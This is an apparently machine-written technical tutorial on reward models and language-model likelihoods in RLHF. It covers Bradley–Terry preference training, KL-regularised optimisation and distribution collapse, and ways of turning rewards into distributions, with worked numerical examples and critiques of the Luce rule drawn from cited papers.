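# Reward models and language-model likelihoods in alignment training

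## What reward models and language models assign to a text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a chatbot replies by sampling from those probabilities. A reward model is a network that takes a question and a complete answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Developers use the two together in alignment training, when they adjust a language model already trained on large amounts of text so that its answers are more helpful and less harmful. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

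A reward model assigns a text a score, while a language model assigns it a probability. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question must sum to one, but scores have no such constraint. Under certain assumptions, one can convert scores into probabilities and back, and much of the theory of alignment training consists of such conversions.

### Likelihood

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Call the user's text the prompt, x, and the answer the response, y. The model stores no list of whole responses. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The product of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur is the likelihood of the response, which is how Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, define the probability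 of a sequence:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 has a likelihood of 0.2, the product of the three. Its log-likelihood is the sum of their natural logarithms, −0.693 − 0.693 − 0.223 = −1.609. Practitioners nearly always work with the sum because the product soon becomes too small for a computer to represent accurately.

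A token's probability is at most one, so adding a token can never raise a response's log-likelihood and in practice almost always lowers it. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-likelihood of about −22.3. A response of 200 such tokens has a log-likelihood of about −44.6, although each token is just as predictable. A low likelihood may therefore mean only that a response is long.

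A language model can assign a high likelihood to a bad response, because developers first train it to raise the likelihood of text that people wrote, errors included. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

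### Rewards from comparisons

Judgements of quality have to come from somewhere else, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred the other response, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source.

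An explicit reward model learns from many such choices. Developers usually build it from a language model. They remove the layer that turns the network's internal state into token probabilities and add a small layer with one output. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The new layer can simply compute a weighted sum of these numbers after the last token, and that sum is the reward, r(x, y).

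Training also requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another at its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its reward, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

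where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Psychologists know the same formula as the Luce choice rule.

For a pair in which the annotator chose response w over response l, training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)). The loss is 0.693 when the scores are equal, 0.127 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.127 when it trails by two, so it is largest when the reward model strongly favors the rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, derives this loss by maximum likelihood. Language models are also trained by maximum likelihood, but on the texts themselves rather than on people's choices between them.

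The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons can't determine whether those points should be there. The added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), since both predict the same preferences. A score of 3 on a medical question and a score of 5 on a request for a poem therefore don't show that the poem was the better answer. Developers sometimes shift the scores to average zero, a convention that adds no information. Comparisons do provide information about the size of the gaps between scores, because doubling every score would change the predictions, for example from a 73% preference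 to an 88% one.

### Three responses, and the trouble with maximising

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model, the language model that alignment training starts from, gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A reward model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely response, A, has the lowest score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then choose B over A about 73% of the time, C over B equally often, and C over A about 88% of the time.

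One could train the language model only to maximize average reward. The reference model's average reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. Moving probability from A or B to C raises the average, which reaches its maximum of 2 only when C has all the probability. The optimal model is therefore deterministic, giving the same response every time. If two responses tied for the highest reward, the model could split the probability between them in any proportion, but all other responses would still have zero probability.

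In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls this "distribution collapse" and separates it from two better-known failures of reinforcement learning. Better exploration would not prevent it, because the best solution is deterministic even if training covers every possible response. A better reward model would not prevent it either, because even a perfect one has a highest-scoring response. As evidence that the collapse occurs in practice, Korbak cites work on translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which training on reward alone made texts less fluent and less varied. Whether a deterministic solution is always a defect is disputed, but most developers try to avoid one.

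### The KL penalty and its optimum

They do so by charging the model for moving away from the reference model. The charge is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters because the terms are weighted by P. If P puts all its probability on C and Q is the reference model, KL(P ‖ Q) is log(1/0.2), or 1.609. In the opposite order the divergence is infinite, because the reference model gives A and B positive probability and P gives them none. KL divergence is not a true distance because of this asymmetry, though Lambert notes that practitioners often call it one.

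The KL-regularised objective combines the reward and the charge. Training looks for the language model p that maximises

average reward under p − β · KL(p ‖ ref)

where ref is the reference model and β, a positive number that the developer picks, is the price of each unit of divergence. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Besides preserving variety, it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to score, and away from odd responses that might earn high scores by mistake. In practice, developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the model in training and subtracting the reference log-likelihood of each from its current one.

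The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Leave out the prompt for brevity. Changing the sign and dividing by β turns the maximisation into a search for the p that minimises

Σ p(y) · [log (p(y) / ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / (ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) need not sum to one. Call their sum Z, the normalising constant, and divide each term by it. The result is a proper distribution, q:

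q(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(p ‖ q) − log Z. Training cannot change Z, because it depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals q, so q is the optimum.

With β = 1 in the example, the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 get multiplied by 1, 2.718 and 7.389. The products are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, and their sum, Z, is 2.793. Division gives 0.179 for A, 0.292 for B and 0.529 for C. This distribution attains 1.027 on the objective. The untouched reference model attains 0.7, and a model that always answers C only 0.391, since it earns a reward of 2 but pays 1.609 for the divergence. Other values of β give other compromises:

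| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Under this formula, a response to which the reference model gives zero probability keeps zero probability, however high its reward. The arbitrary constant in the rewards doesn't affect the optimum, because adding ten points to every reward multiplies every term and Z by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. Z has only three terms in this example, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many to add up. Knowing the formula for the optimum therefore doesn't provide a model that samples from it.

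### Spreading and concentrating

The derivation also shows that maximising a penalised reward is the same task as moving the model p towards a target distribution q. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) builds on this equivalence, treating the reference model as the prior, the reward as evidence and q as the updated belief. Training reduces KL(p ‖ q), which researchers call reverse KL. Forward KL is KL(q ‖ p).

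Forward KL tends to spread probability and reverse KL to concentrate it. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, explains this term by term. In forward KL, a response that has positive probability under the target but none under the model adds an infinite term, so the model has to give some probability to every response the target does. In reverse KL the same response adds zero, because its term is weighted by the model's own probability for it. For example, if the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, a model that always answers C has an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of 0.637. *TMPO* describes such a collapse as free of penalty. That is true of the terms for A and B, which are zero, but the total is still positive because the model gives C more probability than the target does.

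The choice between forward and reverse KL affects where training ends only when the model cannot match the target exactly, because an exact match brings both divergences to zero. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a target that has several separate peaks and a model too simple to reproduce them. Minimizing reverse KL concentrates the model's probability on the main peaks. Minimizing forward KL spreads the probability across all the peaks and may put much of it between them, on responses that the target hardly ever produces.

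A forward KL penalty in the objective does not guarantee variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that switching between forward and reverse KL changes the target distribution, but that variety depends mainly on β and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities. In the table, for example, the optimum under the usual penalty gives C 99.99% of the probability at β = 0.1, so a model that matches it perfectly will almost never produce any other response. Equal rewards do not make rare responses more likely relative to common ones. If A and B both scored 1, the optimum would keep them at the reference ratio of five to three for every value of β.

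### Open questions

So far the reward has been only a score, and the reference model is needed to turn it into probabilities. But the Bradley–Terry model treats exponentiated rewards as strengths, and strengths that sum to one are probabilities. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) ask whether a reward model is therefore itself a distribution, belonging to the annotators. The formula for q can also be rearranged to give rewards from probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this step to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If training amounts to approaching a distribution anyway, it may not need to start from rewards. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proposes assuming an ideal language model from the outset and treating people's choices as evidence about its probabilities.

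## Converting a reward model into a distribution over responses

There are two standard ways to turn a reward model into a distribution over responses. The simpler one exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so each score equals the response's log probability plus a constant. The other keeps the reference model and uses the formula for q, ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. We can also interpret q without reference to optimisation, as a prior belief updated on evidence.

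For the responses A, B and C, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the results differ:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Exponentiated reward alone | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| Reference model and reward, β = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |

In the second row, C is 7.4 times as probable as A, which equals the odds that people choose C over A. In the third row, C is only about three times as probable as A, because the reference model assigned A a higher probability than C.

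Both conversions produce energy-based models, which Dai and Du (2026) describe in the tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*. These models assign each item a number called an energy and a probability proportional to exp(−energy), so a reward is a negative energy. Dai and Du point out that one can always factor a base distribution out of the formula and adjust the energies to compensate, so the versions with and without a base are equally flexible. However, a given score means something different in each conversion, and for text, the conversions also differ in whether the normalizing sum is finite.

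### The reward as a log-probability

Suppose annotators have an implicit preference distribution p* over responses and choose y₁ over y₂ with probability p*(y₁) / [p*(y₁) + p*(y₂)]. This is the Luce rule with probabilities in place of strengths. The assumption comes from psychology, where researchers have used it to build an experimental method, as Dumoulin and colleagues recount. A computer shows a person the current item and a random variation on it, the person picks one, and the pick becomes the current item. If the person follows the rule, then over many rounds each item comes up in proportion to p*, so the experimenters get samples from p* without having a formula for it.

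Dumoulin and colleagues prove that reward-model training recovers the same distribution. They assume that annotators follow the Luce rule exactly and that every possible pair of responses has some chance of coming up for comparison. The best-fitting reward then satisfies

exp(r(y)) ∝ p*(y) for every response y

For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂, let P* be the annotator's probability of choosing y₁ and let P be the reward model's prediction, σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The average training loss on that pair equals the entropy of the annotator's choice plus KL(P* ‖ P). The entropy measures how random the choices are and does not depend on the reward model. So the loss is lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens when P equals P* on every pair that can come up.

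The annotator's probability is a logistic function too. Dividing the top and bottom of the Luce rule by p*(y₁) gives 1 / (1 + p*(y₂)/p*(y₁)), which is σ(log p*(y₁) − log p*(y₂)). Since σ always increases, equal probabilities require equal differences:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log p*(y₁) − log p*(y₂)

Rearranging gives r(y₁) − log p*(y₁) = r(y₂) − log p*(y₂). The left side depends only on y₁ and the right side only on y₂, yet the two sides are equal for every pair, so both must equal some constant C. The reward is therefore r(y) = log p*(y) + C, and exponentiating gives the theorem. C is arbitrary because comparisons cannot determine it.

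The proof requires only that a chain of comparisons connect any two responses, not that annotators compare every pair. If they compare A with B and B with C, the equation also relates A to C. A response outside every chain can have any score without affecting the loss. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to express log p*, and Dumoulin and colleagues warn that the existence of a best fit doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

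One experiment tested this conversion on a case simple enough to plot, in which the "responses" were numbers between −10 and 10. The implicit preference distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5, holding 40% of the probability, and a wider one at 2.5, holding the other 60%. The researchers drew 32,768 pairs uniformly at random, simulated a choice for each pair with the Luce rule, and trained a small network with four hidden layers to predict the choices. Then they exponentiated the network's output and approximated the normalising constant, which is easy in one dimension. The resulting curve reproduced the original distribution, including both peaks.

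The simulated annotator followed the Luce rule by construction, so the result supports the mathematics and the training procedure but is not evidence that people behave this way. Testing that requires real comparisons. The Luce rule also compares the density at single points and ignores how much probability lies around them. In this example, the narrow peak at −2.5 has a standard deviation of 0.25 and a density of about 0.64 at its top, while the wide peak at 2.5 has a standard deviation of 1 and a density of about 0.24. The annotator therefore picks −2.5 over 2.5 about 73% of the time, even though a random draw from p* comes from the wide peak more often.

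Text is also a far larger space than an interval. In an experiment with sentences, Dumoulin and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a maximum length of 50, which allows about 10²²⁴ sequences, and again simulated only 2¹⁵ comparisons. They find it puzzling that so few comparisons can steer a language model, and offer two guesses. Natural language may fill only a small part of the space, from which a pretrained model is good at proposing pairs. Alternatively, there may be too little data to estimate the distribution well, but a rough estimate may be enough to push a model in the right direction. If the second guess is right, reward models can be useful even when they are far from the distribution in the theorem.

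### From the annotators' distribution to a target model

Even a perfect estimate of p* might not be a good chatbot. Dumoulin and colleagues say as much: it isn't obvious that the distribution behind people's choices is one that a model should sample from. *Beyond RLHF* closes this gap by assumption. It supposes that the odds of preferring one response to another equal the ratio of their probabilities under the ideal language model, the target model, raised to a power γ:

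P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = target(y₁)^γ / [target(y₁)^γ + target(y₂)^γ]

The reward r(y) is γ · log target(y) plus a constant, where γ is a positive number. Equivalently, target(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/γ). The paper stresses that this makes the preference model "explicitly a language model".

The exponent γ controls how sharply annotators respond to differences in probability. At γ = 1 the formula is the Luce rule with the target model as p*, which is a demanding assumption for long texts because their likelihoods differ by huge factors. If one 100-token response has a probability of 0.8 for each token and another has 0.7, the first is about 630,000 times as likely, so at γ = 1 annotators would choose it almost every time. At γ = 0.1 they would choose it 79% of the time, which looks more like human judgement. *Beyond RLHF* reports that in practice γ usually lies between 0 and 1.

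A smaller γ produces a more concentrated distribution when one converts rewards back into probabilities. If annotators respond only weakly to differences in the target, a moderate preference implies a large difference in the target. When the scores are 0, 1 and 2, the highest-scoring response, C, has a probability of 0.867 at γ = 0.5, 0.665 at γ = 1 and 0.506 at γ = 2.

γ appears in the formulas where β does, but it describes how people choose, whereas β is a penalty weight that the developer sets. Comparisons alone can't determine γ, because for any finite set of responses, every value of γ fits the same scores equally well and implies a different target distribution. Developers end up tuning it like any other setting.

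*Beyond RLHF* responds to the objection that its assumption is too strong by splitting the assumption into two parts. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, which the paper calls conventional while admitting that it rules out cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The second links people's preferences to the target model. The paper argues that theories of reward maximisation also need some such link but leave it unstated, which is a fair point against them. However, comparisons can refute the Bradley–Terry model but not the link, unless we have some independent knowledge of the target model. Without that knowledge, the link works more like a definition of what counts as ideal.

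### The reward as evidence

The second conversion needs no distribution in the annotators' heads. To apply Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* introduces an event O, roughly that the response is a good one, and sets its probability given the response to exp(r(y)). With β = 1, the rule gives

P(y | O) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / P(O)

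which is q again. The normalising constant now has a meaning. If r(y) is the log of the probability that y is inoffensive, for instance, then q is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are inoffensive, and Z is the chance that a random response from the reference model is inoffensive.

This derivation requires rewards of zero or less, because a probability can't exceed one. Bradley–Terry scores can be positive, but if they have a maximum, we can subtract it from all of them. The scores 0, 1 and 2 become −2, −1 and 0, and their exponentials are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. We can then carry out the update by drawing a response from the reference model, keeping it with probability equal to the exponential of its shifted score, and otherwise discarding it and drawing again. On average this keeps 37.8% of the draws. Of those kept, 17.9% are A, 29.2% are B and 52.9% are C,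 as in the table. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Its simplest form is a filter that discards unacceptable responses and draws another from the model.

Subtracting 3 from the original scores instead of 2 leaves q unchanged but lowers the share of responses that count as good from 37.8% to 13.9%. Comparisons determine how much more the evidence favours one response than another, but not the probability that any response is good. A literal reading in terms of Bayes' rule therefore fits a classifier that outputs real probabilities better than it fits a reward model trained on pairs.

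The Bayesian interpretation also doesn't explain the choice of β. Dividing the reward by β raises the evidence to the power 1/β, so β = 0.5 means counting the same evidence twice. Bayes' rule provides no reason to count it twice rather than once or ten times, and the paper acknowledges that its perspective offers limited guidance on such choices.

The Bayesian reading usefully separates choosing a target from approximating it. An aligned model can go wrong because the target failed to capture what people want or because training never got close to the target, and these problems need different fixes. The exponential is also only one way to build a target. For an absolute rule, such as never cursing, the evidence can be 0 for a response with a curse word and 1 for any other. If A contained one, the update would reduce its probability to 0 and leave B and C with 0.6 and 0.4, in the same proportion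 as before. Exponentials make it easy to combine requirements, because adding two rewards multiplies the evidence. Dai and Du caution that such combinations work only if the components are accurate and on compatible scales.

If the Luce rule holds, the two conversions are simple to relate. The reward is log p*(y) plus a constant, and substituting it into the formula for q gives

q(y) ∝ ref(y) · p*(y)^(1/β)

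The second conversion therefore returns a product rather than the annotators' distribution, and a response needs support from both the reference model and the annotators to be likely. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed this in one dimension by training a model with DPO, which gave the predicted curve at each of three values of β.

Whether the extra factor is a mistake depends on how annotators choose. Dumoulin and colleagues consider that annotators might judge only how much better a response is than its fluency would suggest. The odds would then depend on p*(y)/ref(y) raised to the power β, and q would equal p*. In the example, annotators who choose C over B 73% of the time might hold the distribution in the table's second row and follow the Luce rule, or hold the one in the third row and judge relative to the reference model. The choices would be identical either way, so no number of comparisons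 can distinguish the two explanations.

### Why exponentiated rewards cannot generate text

The first obstacle to building a chatbot that samples responses in proportion to exp(r(y)/γ) is that turning these weights into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over all possible responses, which has too many terms to compute. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020), which adds a learned energy to a language model, the corresponding sum has about 10¹⁸⁸ terms for continuations of only 40 tokens.

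Generating one token at a time doesn't avoid the sum. To give the first token its correct probability, the developer would need the combined weight of every response that begins with it, and that sum is also astronomically long. An ordinary language model doesn't have this problem because, as Dai and Du explain, its network directly outputs scores for the next token and normalises them over the vocabulary alone. A response of 100 tokens takes 100 sums of about 50,000 terms each, or about five million terms in all.

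An unknown total does not by itself prevent the conversion, because the psychologists' method of repeated choices works without it, and a reward model could replace the person making the choices. The more serious problem is which responses would receive most of the probability, as a short derivation shows.

Suppose a response can be any finite string of tokens and no reward is lower than some number m. Each string then adds at least exp(m/γ), which is positive, to the sum of exp(r(y)/γ) over all strings. There are infinitely many strings, so the sum is infinite and dividing by it cannot give a distribution. A lower bound on rewards is realistic, because a model like LLaMA rescales its internal state before the final layer, which keeps any fixed weighted sum of the state's 4,096 numbers bounded. For exp(r(y)/γ) to be proportional to a distribution over all strings, the rewards would need to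 have no lower bound.

A maximum length makes the total finite, but hands nearly all of it to the longest strings. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vⁿ strings of length n. For simplicity, let all strings of length n have the same reward, rₙ. Their combined weight is Vⁿ · exp(rₙ/γ), so one more token multiplies the weight by

V · exp((rₙ₊₁ − rₙ)/γ)

The factor is below one only if each added token lowers the reward by more than γ · log V, or about 10.8γ points for a vocabulary of 50,000. With that vocabulary, if length doesn't affect the reward, strings of the maximum length have 99.998% of the probability. When rewards vary among strings of the same length, the condition applies to γ times the log of the mean of exp(r/γ), an average that gives the most weight to the highest rewards.

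At γ = 1, a model that picks tokens uniformly at random would assign a penalty of 10.8 per token. Fluent text loses far less, about 0.22 for a token with a probability of 0.8. A language model can assign fluent text such small penalties because it gives almost every other string of the same length much less than an equal share of the probability. The reward model would have to penalise gibberish just as heavily, which would require enormous margins. If γ = 1 and one excellent answer of 100 tokens scored 16 points above every other string of that length, annotators would choose it over any single rival 99.99999% of the time. Its probability among strings of that length would still be about 10⁻⁴⁶³, because there are 10⁴⁷⁰ rivals. To reach a probability of one half, it would need a lead of 1,082 points, or 108 points if γ were 0.1. For comparison, the summarisation models trained for *Beyond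 RLHF* earned average reward scores between about 2.4 and 7.9.

Reward-model training can't produce such leads. Annotators mostly compare responses written by language models, so they almost never see random strings of tokens, and the reward model's scores for those strings are extrapolations. The theorem's condition on pairs therefore fails for the strings that dominate the sum. *Beyond RLHF* accepts that sampling from exponentiated rewards is intractable in general and calls the result a "non-generative" language model, which can simulate a person's choice between any two responses but can't generate a response itself.

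### What the reference model changes

With a reference model, the normalising constant Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. If all rewards lie between m and M, then Z lies between exp(m/β) and exp(M/β), however long the responses are, because the reference probabilities sum to one. The reference model already determines how much probability each length receives and how little goes to gibberish. Converting rewards without a reference model is equivalent to using one that gives every string the same probability, which is impossible when there are infinitely many strings.

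The reference model keeps improbable responses rare only if β is large enough. The update can multiply the probability of any group of responses by at most exp((M − m)/β), where M and m are the highest and lowest rewards. With a range of 16 points and β = 1, the limit is about nine million, so strings with a combined probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference model stay below 10⁻⁵. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 10⁶⁹, so if the reward model mistakenly gives some kind of nonsense high scores, that nonsense could still take up most of the distribution.

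Z is an average, so we can estimate it from samples. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes drawing responses from the language model, averaging their exponentiated scores and taking the logarithm to get an estimate of log Z. The estimate can be badly off when a rare response scores very high. Suppose one response in a million scores 20, the rest score 0, and β = 1. The true Z is about 486, because the rare response contributes e²⁰ divided by a million. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss that response and give an estimate of 1 for Z.

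Rejection sampling draws from q without computing Z, but it is very inefficient when good responses are rare. Researchers usually train a language model to approximate q instead. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) samples approximately from q without changing the language model, so it can be used with commercial models that outsiders can access only through an interface. The prior is such a model acting as an agent, which works through a task in steps, and the evidence is exp(r/β), where r is the total reward for an attempt. The method runs several attempts in parallel. At certain steps it randomly resamples them, using weights from a small separate network that predicts future reward, so that promising attempts are copied and poor ones are dropped. If the predictions were exact, the distribution of the weighted attempts would approach q as the number of attempts grew.

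The method did better than prompting alone on simulated online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game. With enough computation per task, it also beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs full access to the model. But Hwang and colleagues wanted a single best attempt from each run, and they could get it by keeping the attempt with the highest reward or weight instead of drawing one at random. Their results are therefore good evidence for the search procedure, but much weaker evidence that q is the right distribution to draw responses from.

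## Checking whether human comparisons fit the assumed distribution

Both conversions assume that one set of scores describes how people choose. Treating those scores as log-probabilities also assumes the Luce rule, which is doubtful because texts differ in length and an answer can be worded in many ways. Disagreement between annotators and cyclic preferences cast doubt on the assumption that one set of scores describes people's choices.

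### Length

Under the Luce rule, an annotator tends to pick whichever response has the higher probability under p*, the implicit preference distribution. Long responses nearly always have low probabilities, so an annotator whose ideal texts are almost all long may still pick the short ones. Suppose p* spreads 99% of its probability evenly over a million long texts and 1% evenly over ten short ones. Each short text is about a thousand times as probable as each long one, so an annotator comparing a short text with a long one picks the short one 99.9% of the time, even though only 1% of samples from p* are short.

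Dumoulin and colleagues measured this effect with language models. They trained one model on sentences of fewer than 50 tokens, a second on sentences of up to 20 tokens and a third on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Each model served as the p* of a synthetic annotator that compared sentences generated by the first model. The table gives the probability that each annotator preferred a short sentence (20 tokens or fewer) to a long one (30 or more).

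| Sentences behind the annotator's p* | Luce rule | Length-normalised rule |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths | 99% | 36% |
| Short only | 100% | 100% |
| Long only | 97% | 5% |

The annotator built from long sentences preferred short ones 97% of the time. But in the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen responses are on average a little longer than the rejected ones.

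The repair in the last column replaces p*(y) in the Luce rule with p*(y)^(1/|y|), where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so length alone no longer makes a response less likely to be chosen. Under this normalised rule, the same annotator chose short sentences only 5% of the time. But the rule implies much less decisive annotators. If two 100-token responses have geometric means of 0.8 and 0.7, it predicts that people choose the first only 53% of the time, whereas the plain Luce rule predicts that they choose it almost always.

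### Number of wordings

Suppose a question has two equally good answers, one with nine phrasings and the other with one. An annotator who likes all ten texts equally gives them equal rewards, and exponentiating and normalizing those rewards gives each text a probability of 10%. The first answer therefore has a total probability of 90%, only because there are more ways to say it.

Choice theorists know this as the red-bus/blue-bus objection to the Luce rule. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. A blue bus is then added that differs from the red one only in color. We would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses. But the Luce rule keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two options fixed regardless of what other options are available, a property called independence of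 irrelevant alternatives. It therefore predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time, which reduces driving from a half to a third.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that the objection applies to text, where almost every message has near-equivalents. The paper analyzes inclusive learning, which trains a language model on comparisons by treating the model's own log-likelihood as the reward. In its example, 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another. Training makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. If the first idea has ten wordings and the second has n, the model expresses the first with probability 15/(15 + n), which is 60% when n is 10 but 13% when n is 100. Longer ideas have more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect this kind of training to favor long messages.

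The length problem and the bias towards long texts have the same cause, although they may seem to contradict each other. The Luce rule links people's choices to the probabilities of single texts, while the frequency of a kind of text also depends on how many such texts exist. Predicting choices from p* therefore gives short texts too many wins, and inferring p* from choices gives long texts too much probability.

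Both problems arise because how good a text is differs from how often a model should produce it. If one good answer can be phrased well in nine ways and another in only one, the model shouldn't give the first answer nine times as often for that reason. Quality also doesn't simply rise with likelihood. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls at very low and very high likelihoods, but it also cites evidence that human preference data favor familiar text.

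A reference model can correct for the number of wordings. Suppose it gives each of Xu and colleagues' two ideas a probability of one half, regardless of how many wordings the idea has. The rewards learned from comparisons are log 1.5 higher for the first idea's wordings, so with β = 1 the update gives the two ideas probabilities of 60% and 40% for any n. The correction depends on how well the reference model divides probability between ideas.

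When annotators compare pairs of responses, ordinary reward training followed by optimisation also avoids the failure that Xu and colleagues found in inclusive learning. It breaks down when they choose among three or more. To show this, Xu and colleagues asked two OpenAI models whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer concisely and GPT-4 more informatively. Simulated annotators wanted an informative answer 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests, but one trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did worse than chance. In those sets, the 70% of choices that went to informative answers was split three ways, so each received about 23%, while the concise answer received 30%. The reward model based its scores on these individual shares, so it scored the concise answer highest.

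### Annotators who disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one set of scores. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated this with two coffee drinkers, reusing the two peaks from their earlier simulation to represent preferred temperatures. One drinker likes iced coffee and has the narrow peak at −2.5, and the other likes hot coffee and has the wide peak at 2.5. Each round, the simulation picked a drinker at random, choosing the iced-coffee drinker 40% of the time. It recorded which of two random temperatures that drinker preferred, but not which drinker it was. A model that assumed a single annotator learned a distribution that peaked between the two favorites, at a lukewarm temperature that neither drinker enjoys.

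People barely notice differences between temperatures near their own favorite, which pulls the overall result towards the middle. The hot-coffee drinker, whose ideal is 2.5, picks it over 2.0 only 53% of the time. The iced-coffee drinker dislikes both but almost always picks the cooler one, so 2.0 wins 68% of these comparisons overall. The same happens on the cold side, so each favorite loses to a temperature slightly closer to the middle.

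A repeat of the experiment used sentences, with the length-normalised rule to remove the bias described above. Half the comparisons came from an annotator built from short sentences and half from one built from long sentences. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the trained model correctly learned to write both.

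According to *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on research led by Cassidy Laidlaw and Anand Siththaranjan, a reward model trained on preferences from a mixed group ranks responses by Borda count, which is how often each one beats the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by the average value people place on each response. In the talk's example, responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Below a threshold, everyone values a response at its number. Above it, half the people value a response at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. The average value rises all the way to 1, but the learned reward peaks just before the threshold.

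A Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding near-copies of one response can substantially change the rewards learned for a mixed group. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. Procaccia and colleagues instead give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a test with answers and annotations from language models, this made the learned rewards much less sensitive to added near-copies.

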